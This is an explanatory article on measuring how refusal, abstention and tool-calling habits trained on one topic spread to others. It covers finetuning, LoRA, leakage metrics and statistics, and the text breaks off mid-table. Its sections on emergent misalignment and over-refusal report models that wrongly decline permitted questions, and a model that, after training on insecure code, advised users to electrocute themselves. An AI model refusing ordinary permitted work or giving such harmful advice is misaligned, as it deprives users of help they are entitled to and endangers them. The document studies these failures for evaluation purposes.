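# How abstention, refusal and tool-calling habits trained on one topic spread to others, and how to measure it

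## Training a model to behave differently on one topic

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The company that builds it trains it first on an enormous body of text and then on examples of helpful conversation, after which it will respond to questions about almost anything. Organisations that want more specific behaviour often train the model further on their own examples, which is called finetuning. In narrow finetuning, all the examples come from one topic or task. This sometimes changes the model's behaviour on other topics too, although people usually expect it not to. For example, a model that has learnt to decline one sort of question may begin to decline others. The spread of a trained habit to queries outside the topic is called leakage.

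Suppose an office gives its staff a general assistant and trains a separate copy of the model to behave differently on each of three topics. On legal questions, the model should abstain, meaning it answers that it does not know or cannot tell, because staff have caught it inventing case law. On medical questions, it should make a tool call, which is structured output that triggers outside software. In this case the software is a retrieval tool that searches a library of clinical guidelines and returns passages for the model to use. On financial questions, it should refuse, meaning it answers that it will not or may not help, because the office has no licence to give investment advice.

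Abstention and refusal look similar to a user, but abstaining implies that the model doesn't know the answer, while refusing implies that it isn't permitted to give one. Leakage of each behavior therefore causes a different problem. A model that abstains on a soup recipe gives the user false information about what it knows. A model that refuses the recipe is only unhelpful. One that searches the clinical library for it wastes time and money, and may then answer from passages about sodium intake.

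### Why train the habit into the weights

The office could simply write an instruction. Most chat systems accept a system prompt, text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, and a sentence there about personal finance takes a minute to add or remove. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends prompting before finetuning and says prompting may be all an application needs. It also lists several advantages of finetuning. A training set can hold far more examples than fit into one request. Prompts can be shorter, which saves time and money on every query, and they don't have to include sensitive material. A smaller, cheaper model may do the job of a larger one, and training can correct a model that fails to follow its instructions.

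In the legal case, the number of examples probably matters most, since people find it easier to sort two thousand questions into legal and other than to write down the rule they sorted by. In the medical case, the attraction is cost, because the office would like to run a small model and small models are more likely to ignore an instruction to search first. In the financial case, what matters is that the model behaves reliably when questions are reworded. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) compared finetuning with methods that act only when the model answers, and tested whether abstention on a concept carried over to the things that fall under it. Abstention on those things dropped by 7% with finetuning and by 21 to 26% with the other methods, although the finetuned models did not refuse especially often to begin with.

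According to the same work, finetuning risks damaging performance on unrelated tasks because it changes the model's parameters. A prompt doesn't change them, so deleting the prompt restores the original model.

### How supervised finetuning works

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used piece of training software, describes supervised finetuning as the simplest and most common way to adapt a language model to a set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer. For the financial case the prompt might be "Should I move my savings into index funds?" and the target "I can't help with financial questions." The set can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide asks for at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. (OpenAI has since closed its finetuning service to new users and is winding it down, so an office starting today would more likely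 train an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.)

The software splits prompt and target into tokens and runs them through the model. At each position in the target, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the target tokens so far. The loss adds up how improbable the model found the correct ones:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

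Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the target, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the original model gives the opening token "I" a probability of 0.02 because it is more likely to begin with "It depends". That token contributes 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it contributes 0.1. Later tokens contribute less even before training, since "help" is already likely after "I can't". Much of the loss in such an example therefore comes from the first few tokens, where the model starts either to refuse or to answer.

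Then comes the weight update. The software computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples, and training may go through the whole set several times; one full pass is an epoch. The office supplies only the targets and never specifies that the topic is finance. Any change to the weights that makes the targets more probable lowers the loss.

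### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. A layer that used to turn its input $x$ into $W_0x$ now computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original at the first step. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 32, the adapter (the pair $A$ and $B$) has about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues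 reduced the file that stores a finetuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Small adapters suit an office with three special topics, because one server can hold many of them in memory with a single copy of the original model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out this advantage, and also found that LoRA learns as well as full finetuning on small and medium instruction datasets. It compared the two methods by loss, which measures how well a model fits its training examples, so it doesn't show whether a habit trained with LoRA spreads to other topics as far as one trained with full finetuning.

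A loaded adapter acts on every query. The term $BAx$ is added whether the question is about bonds or soup, and the answer about soup stays the same only if training happens to leave $A$ and $B$ with little effect on such inputs.

### What the model receives

A chat model receives more text than the user types. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like any other language model, continues a single sequence of tokens, so software must first turn the conversation into one. It does this with a chat template, which is the fixed text and markers placed around each message. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn, the message follows, another marker ends the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts writing. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and Hugging Face warns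 that using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance.

A complete training example for the medical case would run as follows. It offers the model one tool, a function named search_guidelines, with the description "Search current clinical guidelines" and a single required argument, query, which is a string of text. The prompt is a user's question: "How long should an adult take amoxicillin for a sinus infection?" The target contains no prose at all, only the call:

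`{"name": "search_guidelines", "arguments": {"query": "amoxicillin duration adult sinusitis"}}`

The template joins these into one sequence: the tool description, the user-turn marker, the question, an end marker, the assistant-turn marker, the call, and a final end marker. The loss usually covers only the call and its end marker. The earlier tokens still affect the update because the model uses them as context to predict the call. A fuller dataset would also include the passages the tool returned and the answer the model should write from them.

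Much of that context is the same whatever the topic. A question about bread would arrive between the same markers and under the same tool description. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends taking the instructions that worked best before finetuning and repeating them in every training example, which makes the constant part even longer.

### Spread that the office wants and spread that it does not

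Training a model to refuse financial questions is useful only if the refusal spreads beyond the exact questions in the training set, since staff will almost never type those word for word. The office wants the model to refuse financial questions that are worded differently ("is it daft to buy shares right now"), written in other languages, or about products the examples never mention. It does not want the model to refuse a request for a lentil soup recipe. The trained behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as a success or a failure depends only on the query.

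Some queries are neither clearly on the topic nor clearly off it, and the office has to decide how to classify them. A teenager's homework on compound interest uses the vocabulary of finance but is really arithmetic. "What does a bankruptcy lawyer do?" could be a legal question or a careers question. No measurement can settle these cases, and an evaluator who leaves them undecided will end up scoring the same answer as right one day and wrong another.

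Wanted and unwanted spread can also increase together. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* found that models abstained more often on narrower concepts than on broad ones, and the abstention carried over better, but specificity, which measures how well behavior on other subjects is preserved, got worse. This pattern generally held across the techniques tested, so we can't assume that prompting avoids it.

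*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a dataset whose 14,999 public training examples all contain a tool call. A model trained on it called a mortgage calculator when someone asked about compound interest. The ten sample lines in OpenAI's guide to supervised finetuning follow the same pattern, since each pairs a question about the weather in a different American city with a call to a weather function. They are fine for illustrating the file format, but a dataset modeled on them would have no examples of leaving the tool alone.

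In its best-practice guide, OpenAI warns developers about the equivalent problem with refusals. If 60% of the answers in a training set are "I cannot answer this" but only 5% should be in real use, OpenAI expects the model to refuse too often. In the office's simplest dataset, 100% of the targets are refusals.

The usual test would miss all of this. OpenAI advises developers to hold back some of their examples for testing, and to keep this test set similar in make-up to the training set. The office would therefore test its financial model on financial questions, and a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

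### Other meanings of "leakage"

"Leakage" has two older meanings in machine learning, and both can come up in the same project. In privacy research, it means that a model reveals private data from its training set, as when the medical model recites a patient's details. In evaluation, it means that test questions were in the training data, so a good score reflects memory; this is more often called "contamination". Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination in the open-weight models they tested, since they did not control the original training.

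Leakage here means that a behaviour trained on one topic spreads to others, not that information escapes. The amount of leakage is how much more often the finetuned model shows the behaviour on off-topic queries than the original model did on the same queries.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow domain becomes broadly harmful. Domingues and colleagues define it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by finetuning, occurs on prompts outside the training domain, has content outside that domain, and is not explained by a loss of ability. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered it when they finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code and the model gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming, including advice to users to electrocute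 themselves. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code with a benign educational framing, did not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, after the model had learnt most of the coding task. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with thirteen datasets and found effects ranging from a large shift to almost none, with no clear relation to model size.

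Harmless training data can also change how a model behaves on other topics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant names a bird species, always using a nineteenth-century name. The model then behaved in other contexts as though it were living in that century. For example, it said there were 38 American states and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan answers to political questions. In both experiments the off-topic behaviour differed from the trained behaviour, whereas the office's problem is that the same refusal appears on the wrong topic. Betley and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as one instance of a general phenomenon, but they offer no theory that predicts which narrow datasets will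 have broad effects, and they doubt that a general theory will be easy to find.

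## How to measure leakage

To measure leakage, an evaluator puts two sets of queries to the finetuned model, one from the trained topic and one from outside it. Each answer scores 1 if it shows the trained behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The average score on the first set is the on-topic rate, and the average on the second is the off-topic rate. For $n$ off-topic queries with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$,

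$$\text{off} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

The evaluator then puts the same off-topic queries to the original model and subtracts its rate:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{off}_{\text{finetuned}} - \text{off}_{\text{original}}$$

In an invented example, the office's financial model refuses 60 of 500 off-topic queries (12%), and the original model refuses 10 of the same 500 (2%). Leakage is therefore 10 percentage points.

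### The baseline

The original model already refuses some requests, hedges on some questions and calls tools when they are available, at rates that vary widely. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) asked Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model, questions about world politics. The model refused 25% of them before the researchers modified it. An evaluator who trained that model to refuse medical questions, and tested it on the political ones only afterwards, would wrongly attribute those 25 points of refusal to the training.

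Baselines can also differ within one experiment. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained three models on twelve narrow behaviours. Before this training, the models mostly showed the behaviours at rates near 0%, but Llama-3.1-8B already showed one of them, reasoning step by step even when told not to, at a noticeable rate.

The baseline run needs the same system prompt, tool descriptions and sampling settings as the main run. For instance, if the original medical model's prompt left out the clinical search tool, the model would have no tool to call, and its call rate of zero would not be a valid baseline.

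Subtraction gives the net change, which can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose that 8 of the 60 queries refused by the finetuned model are among the 10 that the original refused. The finetuned model then refuses 52 new queries and answers 2 that it used to refuse. Researchers in model editing, which tries to change a single fact or opinion in a finished model, use a measure that counts both kinds of change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, call the inputs that an edit ought to affect its scope. An edit that updates the British prime minister should also change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and leave unrelated answers alone. Following earlier work in the field, they score each method on edit success (ES) and drawdown (DD):

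$$\text{ES} = \Pr[f_{\text{edited}}(x_{\text{in}}) = y_{\text{in}}], \qquad \text{DD} = \Pr[f_{\text{edited}}(x_{\text{out}}) \neq f_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{out}})]$$

Edit success is the share of in-scope inputs that get the desired answer $y_{\text{in}}$. Drawdown is the share of out-of-scope inputs whose answer changes at all. If we count only changes in whether the office's model refuses, its drawdown is 54 out of 500, or 10.8%, which is close to its leakage. But a model that began refusing 50 of the queries and stopped refusing a different 50 would have zero leakage and a drawdown of 20%.

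### Near and far queries

The off-topic rate depends heavily on which off-topic queries the evaluator chooses. Far queries, such as the lentil soup recipe, have no link to the trained topic. Near queries resemble the topic without belonging to it. For the financial model, they might include requests for a history essay on the crash of 1929 or a short story about a banker.

Mitchell and colleagues built near queries automatically by converting each question into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picking questions whose embeddings were close to that of the edited question. For an edit to the USS Lawrence's vessel type, a near query might be about the USS Sumner's. Ordinary finetuning on ten edits at once changed 5.4% of answers to randomly chosen out-of-scope questions and 10.9% of answers to near ones. That experiment edited facts in a 770-million-parameter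 model, so it is weak evidence about refusals in a modern chat model, but testing only on far queries will probably make leakage look smaller than it is.

The on-topic set also needs difficult cases, such as "Should I put my bonus into the house or leave it where it is?", which is a financial question with hardly any financial vocabulary. In the same comparison, edit success for finetuning was 0.57 when the in-scope questions were rewordings and 0.32 when they included questions that required some inference.

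Near and far rates should be reported separately, because a pooled rate depends heavily on the proportion of near queries in the test set. A model that refuses 30% of near queries and 2% of far ones would have a pooled refusal rate of 16% on a set split evenly between them, but 4.8% on a set with one near query in ten. To forecast the rate its staff will see, the office can weight the two rates by how often each kind of query arrives.

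Artificial tasks avoid the problem of borderline queries. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models to refuse one of two copying tasks and tested them on an equal mix of both, with every test item clearly belonging to one task. It also tracked the refusal rate on each task throughout finetuning, which shows whether unwanted refusals appear at the same time as the wanted ones or later.

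To measure whether abstention has spread, an evaluator needs off-topic questions that can be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog, prescribed at 5mg/kg, without saying what the dog weighs. A model should decline to name a dose whether or not it was trained to abstain on legal questions. Part of the benchmark consists of maths and science problems, each paired with a copy that has the necessary information deleted. An evaluator could use the complete problems to measure leakage and the incomplete ones to check that the model still abstains when it should.

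### Removing near-domain answers

Some evaluators remove near cases after the model has answered. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to give reckless financial advice, then asked it questions about other topics. A second model judged whether each answer was misaligned. Some of the misaligned answers were reckless financial advice, which is poor evidence of a broad change because it is the trained behaviour. Nadaf therefore had the judge flag answers about the trained subject and excluded them from the rate of broad misalignment.

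The exclusion lowered that rate from 0.337 to 0.226. In a second version of the model, which Nadaf prevented from changing certain directions in its weights during training, the rate fell from 0.333 to 0.209. Each version produced about 700 completions. So roughly a third of the apparent breadth was the narrow habit appearing in answers to other questions. The exclusion also widened the gap between the two versions from 0.004 to 0.017, although Nadaf gives no interval for that difference.

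This filter is applied to the answers, so it would discard some refusals that are leaks. If the office's model answers a request for soup with "I can't help with financial questions", the filter would remove that answer because it is about finance, even though it is the kind of leak the office is looking for. For refusals and abstentions, the evaluator should sort by query.

### Detecting the behaviour

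A string detector searches each answer for fixed phrases such as "I can't help with". It costs almost nothing to run, always gives the same result for the same answer, and suits a model trained to decline with one fixed sentence. It misses answers that decline in other ways. García-Ferrero and colleagues could not get pattern matching to work on the models they studied, which often responded to sensitive political questions by repeating the government's account, changing the subject or leaving out important facts. A string detector also flags answers that give the user most of what they wanted, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with the oven temperature, but here is the rest of the recipe".

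String detectors can also distort the baseline. Suppose the original model declines 2% of off-topic queries in its own words, and the finetuned model declines the same 2% using the sentence from its training data. A detector that matches only that sentence will report 2 points of leakage, even though only the wording changed.

Tool calls are easier to detect because they have a fixed structure. A parser (software that reads text according to a formal grammar) can check whether an answer contains valid JSON, the bracketed format of the medical example, and whether it names an available function and includes the required arguments. If the model leaves out a closing bracket, a strict parser will record no call, even though the habit has leaked. If a user asks what a tool call looks like and the model prints one as an example, a lenient parser will wrongly record a leak. A sensible compromise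 is to count malformed calls as attempts and report them separately, since the user's software can't run them but the model has still failed to answer the question.

The third option is a model judge, a second language model that reads the query and the answer and labels the behaviour. It can recognise a refusal in any wording. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to decide whether an answer was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but leakage rates are often low, and at low rates false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of ordinary answers and misses a share $b$ of real cases, then a true rate $p$ will come out as

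$$p_{\text{measured}} = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

If both error rates were 12%, for example, the office's true rates of 12% and 2% would be measured as 21.1% and 13.5%. Subtracting the baseline removes the constant $a$, but the measured leakage is still 7.6 points instead of the true 10. The evaluator can correct this by labelling a sample of answers by hand to estimate $a$ and $b$, then dividing the measured leakage by $1-a-b$. This correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Finetuning can change the length and style of answers, which may affect those rates, so it is better to label samples from both models.

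Judge errors can be hard to notice. Nadaf's judge scored alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. On one set of 2,100 answers, the judge used only ten different scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers received either 20 or 30, so the misalignment rate depended largely on which of those two scores the judge gave. Nadaf also found that another way of reading the scores would have turned a coherence score of 85 into 8, because the judge's software produced numbers one digit at a time. Every answer would then have failed the coherence test without any error message.

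Nadaf therefore ran three checks before relying on the judge. The judge had to score known good and bad examples correctly, flag at least 15% of answers from a model already known to be misaligned, and flag almost none from the original model. It passed all three, flagging 24% of the misaligned model's answers and none of the original model's 400. The office could run the same checks with a few hand-written refusals, a model that refuses everything and the original model.

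Broken output needs its own label. When Loos and Eberle combined parts of the original and finetuned models, between 17% and 41% of completions in one task collapsed into repetition. Such completions contain no refusals or tool calls, so a detector that checks only for those behaviours would count them as free of leakage on off-topic prompts.

### Full and partial refusals

A finetuned model might answer the compound-interest homework with "I can't advise on savings, but here is the formula", followed by a correct solution. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the definition. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, including answers that express uncertainty, add caveats or address only part of the question. A stricter definition would count only answers that give the user nothing.

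The definition of refusal affects the rates of both the original and the finetuned model. Suppose the original model adds a caveat to 20% of its off-topic answers, and the finetuned model refuses those same queries outright. Under the broad definition, which counts answers with caveats as refusals, both models score 20% and leakage is zero. Leakage is 20 points under the strict definition, which counts only outright refusals. We can avoid this problem by labeling responses as answered, partly answered or declined, then calculating leakage both with and without partial answers counted as refusals.

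Abstention and refusal also need separate labels if the office has trained both. AbstentionBench counts both "I can't answer" and "I don't know" as abstention, which is reasonable for testing whether models give overconfident answers. But with that definition, the office couldn't tell whether its legal habit or its financial habit had leaked.

### Repeated samples and error bars

Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same query can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Evaluators therefore often sample several responses per query. Loos and Eberle used 43 to 150 prompts per task and sampled 20 responses to each, so each rate is based on 860 to 3,000 responses.

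Answers to the same prompt are not independent. In the extreme case, the model either always refuses a given prompt or never does, so 20 samples of it give no more information than one. With 100 such prompts and a refusal rate of 10%, the correct standard error is 3 percentage points, which is what the usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives when $n$ is the 100 prompts. Using the 2,000 answers as $n$ gives 0.7 points, which is too small.

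Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question first and treating the question as the unit. When two models answer the same questions, as they do here, he recommends working with the difference on each one. If $d_i$ is the finetuned model's average score on query $i$ minus the original's, then

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

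In the office's 500 queries, with one answer from each model, $d_i$ is 1 for 52 queries, −1 for 2 and 0 for the rest. The standard error is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 7.3 to 12.7 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.6. Pairing the answers by query lowers the standard error more when the two models tend to refuse the same queries, and it requires no extra data.

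Queries can also be related to each other. If an evaluator writes 50 questions and has each translated into ten languages, the 500 results come from 50 clusters. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.9 times larger on a mathematics benchmark built this way, and three times larger on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Loos and Eberle calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap over prompts. They repeatedly resample the prompts with replacement, recalculate the rate each time and take the interval from the spread of results. This needs a reasonable number of prompts because, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out, both clustered standard errors and cluster bootstrap estimates of error are too small when there are few clusters (here, prompts). Work on emergent misalignment often uses a standard set of only eight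 questions. When Nadaf sampled 400 answers per model from that set, three of the questions never produced a misaligned answer from any model, and one question dominated the results.

Sampling more answers per query reduces noise, but each extra sample helps less than the one before. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1, two samples per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. An office that can collect 2,000 answers will usually learn more by asking 1,000 queries twice each than by asking 100 queries twenty times each.

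Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, just to get steadier results. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so a query with a 40% chance of refusal at the normal setting might never be refused. A majority vote over several samples can also hide such refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues take five answers to each prompt and combine the judge's labels, weighted by how probable each answer was, into one score. They count the prompt as refused if the score favours refusal, so two refusals among five equally weighted answers would count as no refusal. This is reasonable for classifying prompts, which was their purpose, but it could miss a habit that had leaked weakly into every topic.

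### Measuring probabilities directly

The evaluator can sometimes measure leakage without sampling, by reading the model's probabilities. If every training target began "I can't help with financial questions", the evaluator can calculate the probability of that opening after each off-topic query, in both the finetuned model and the original. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would show that the habit had begun to spread, and the evaluator could miss it in a few hundred sampled answers. The method works less well if the model reasons before it answers or varies the wording of its refusals.

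Measuring probabilities can also be too sensitive. Nadaf trained one copy of the model on harmful examples from four domains and another on the same amount of harmless material, also from four domains. The judge found misalignment in 26.9% of the first copy's answers and 1.0% of the second's. Yet the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose by similar amounts in both, 128.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in the first copy and 115.2 in the second. Most of that shift would have happened with any finetuning of this kind. An office that measures probabilities should therefore train a control model on the same financial questions with ordinary answers, and compare the refusing model with both the control and the original.

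### When no leaks appear

If the office tests 100 off-topic queries and the model refuses none of them, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the usual standard error is zero and the confidence interval is a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses this case to argue against using the usual formula on small test sets. In the paper's simulations of 100-question tests with a wide range of true rates, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

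We can work out directly what the 100 queries rule out. If the true rate is $p$ and the queries are independent, the probability of seeing no leaks is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A model that leaks on 3% of queries would therefore pass such a test about one time in twenty. If staff sent it 20,000 off-topic queries a month, it would wrongly refuse 600. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so ruling out a 1% leak rate with the same confidence takes about 300 queries without a leak, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

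For ordinary reporting, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, both available in standard software. For zero leaks out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 3.7%. Its upper limit is a little higher than the one calculated above because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

### The trade-off curve

Each rate is hard to interpret without the other, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect on-topic rate. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless finetuning damages safety, trained some models to refuse as a control. It could not determine whether those models had stayed safe or had lost the ability to answer selectively.

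A single training run gives one pair of rates. Training for longer, or with fewer contrast examples (examples outside the topic that show the ordinary behaviour), usually gives a different pair. Plotting the on-topic rate against the off-topic rate for several settings gives a trade-off curve. The curve runs from a model that never refuses, where both rates are 0, to one that always refuses, where both are 1. A model that refused at random, regardless of topic, would lie on the straight line between these two points. The further the curve rises above that line, the better the method separates the topic from everything else.

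García-Ferrero and colleagues measured several points on such a curve. They steered Qwen3-Next-80B to refuse political questions by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it ran, and increased the steering strength step by step. Refusals of political questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on 100 general prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of the general prompts. When the researchers aimed for 100%, the model refused most of the general prompts too.

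*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found a similar pattern with several steering vectors. As the steering strength increased, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and the gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the curve for finetuning could have a different shape. Still, both experiments show why one should compare methods at several strengths. If one finetuned model refuses more than another on every topic, the two may lie on the same curve, and the difference may come entirely from how long each was trained rather than from the training method.

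### One number for two rates

People choosing between models often want a single score. The simplest is the gap, on − off, which is 0 for any model that ignores the topic and 1 for a perfect one. Mitchell and colleagues plot the equivalent for model editing, edit success minus drawdown. Another common choice is the harmonic mean of the on-topic rate and the share of off-topic queries that the model handles normally:

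$$H = \frac{2 \cdot \text{on} \cdot (1 - \text{off})}{\text{on} + 1 - \text{off}}$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. A model that refuses everything has an on-topic rate of 1 and a normal-handling rate of 0, so its $H$ is 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. But a model that refuses half of all queries at random has an $H$ of 0.5, even though its gap is 0. $H$ also uses the raw off-topic rate, so refusals that the original model would have made anyway lower the finetuned model's score.

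The following figures are invented. The office receives 1,000 queries, 50 of them financial, and has two models to choose from.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic rate | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Off-topic rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Financial queries refused, of 50 | 49 | 40 |
| Financial queries answered | 1 | 10 |
| Other queries refused, of 950 | 380 | 95 |
| $H$ | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Model B has the better $H$, and most offices would probably prefer it. But more than two thirds of B's refusals are mistakes, even though its $H$ of 0.85 sounds good. For model A, the share is nearly nine in ten. Off-topic queries outnumber financial ones by nineteen to one, so even a low rate of off-topic refusals produces many mistakes. $H$ doesn't reflect this because it weights the rates equally, regardless of how many queries each covers.

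Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, depends on the traffic. It is 11% for A and 30% for B. Kirichenko and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for abstention. Recall corresponds to the on-topic rate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the office's queries, F1 would be 0.20 for A and 0.43 for B. These scores are realistic only if the test set has a realistic mix of queries. If half the test queries were financial, B's precision would rise to 89% without any change in the model.

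The other thing missing from $H$ is the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that answering a financial question costs the office $c_m$, perhaps in legal risk, and that wrongly refusing another question costs $c_w$. If a share $q$ of the traffic is financial, the average cost per query is

$$q\,(1-\text{on})\,c_m + (1-q)\,\text{off}\,c_w$$

Model A answers 9 fewer financial questions than B but wrongly refuses 285 more of the others, so it is the better choice only if $c_m$ is more than about 32 times $c_w$. That may well be true for a firm that could lose its licence over one piece of investment advice, in which case the firm should choose A, the model with the lower $H$. If half of the 1,000 queries were financial, A would answer 90 fewer financial questions than B and wrongly refuse only 150 more of the others, so it would be the better choice if $c_m$ were more than about 1.7 times $c_w$.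 $H$ would still be 0.74 for A and 0.85 for B.

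## Abstention and refusal: what has been recorded

In most research on abstention, researchers try to stop a model from inventing answers by training it to say "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong, whatever the subject. Unlike the office's legal habit, which depends on a question's topic, this habit depends on what the model knows. The experiments are still useful here because they measure how often a model abstains when it shouldn't, and some test this on domains missing from the training data.

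### Building the training data

The method is usually called refusal-aware tuning, although it trains models to abstain rather than refuse. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a dataset once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They kept the correct answer as the training target for questions the model got right. For the rest, one version of the method replaced the target with an expression of ignorance, such as "It is impossible to know", and another kept the correct answer but added "I am unsure" after it. The questions have to be sorted again for each model, because two models rarely get exactly the same questions right.

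In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question, because a single answer can be right by luck. The simplest version of their method treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. A more detailed version, Multisample, turns all ten answers into training examples and replaces the wrong ones with an apology. If the model gets a question right three times in ten, the question appears three times with a correct answer and seven times with the apology, so the training data reflect how often the model was right.

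*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses questions that nobody could answer because they lack necessary information. In the target response, the model declines to guess, then asks for the missing information or names it. About half the examples in the supervised stage are answerable questions, to keep the model from becoming biased towards one kind of response.

To count unwanted abstentions, researchers go back to the original model. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) calls a question known if the original model answers it correctly and unknown if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues use the same idea in what they call the over-conservativeness score:

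$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{\text{known questions that the tuned model declines}}{\text{known questions}}$$

This resembles an off-topic rate, but it is measured on known questions instead of off-topic ones. The baseline is zero by construction, since the original model answered all of these questions. It counts as leakage only loosely, because a known question may well be on a subject where the training data contained many abstentions.

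### Abstaining on known questions

Yang and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set. On new TriviaQA questions, the simplest tuned version declined 47.7% of the questions whose answers it didn't know and 9.9% of those it did. The Multisample version declined 67.7% of the unknown questions and 15.9% of the known ones. Two other versions, which were also trained to state their confidence, fell between these on both measures. Among the tuned versions, those that declined more unknown questions also declined more known ones. The untuned model, given a prompt that allowed it to admit ignorance, did worse than the simplest tuned version on both measures, declining 33.8% of the unknown questions and 12.5% of the known ones.

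Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report higher rates in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and another on open questions from TriviaQA. Four fifths of the training targets were "I don't know". They tested each copy on held-out questions from the same source and on a second dataset, ARC-Challenge for multiple choice and Natural Questions for open questions. They also included a control that most abstention studies lack by tuning a model on the same kind of questions with ordinary answers throughout.

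The table gives percentages of all test questions. Zhu and colleagues classify every answer as correct, wrong or declined, so the declined rates here are 100% minus the correct and wrong rates.

| | MMLU (trained) | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA (trained) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
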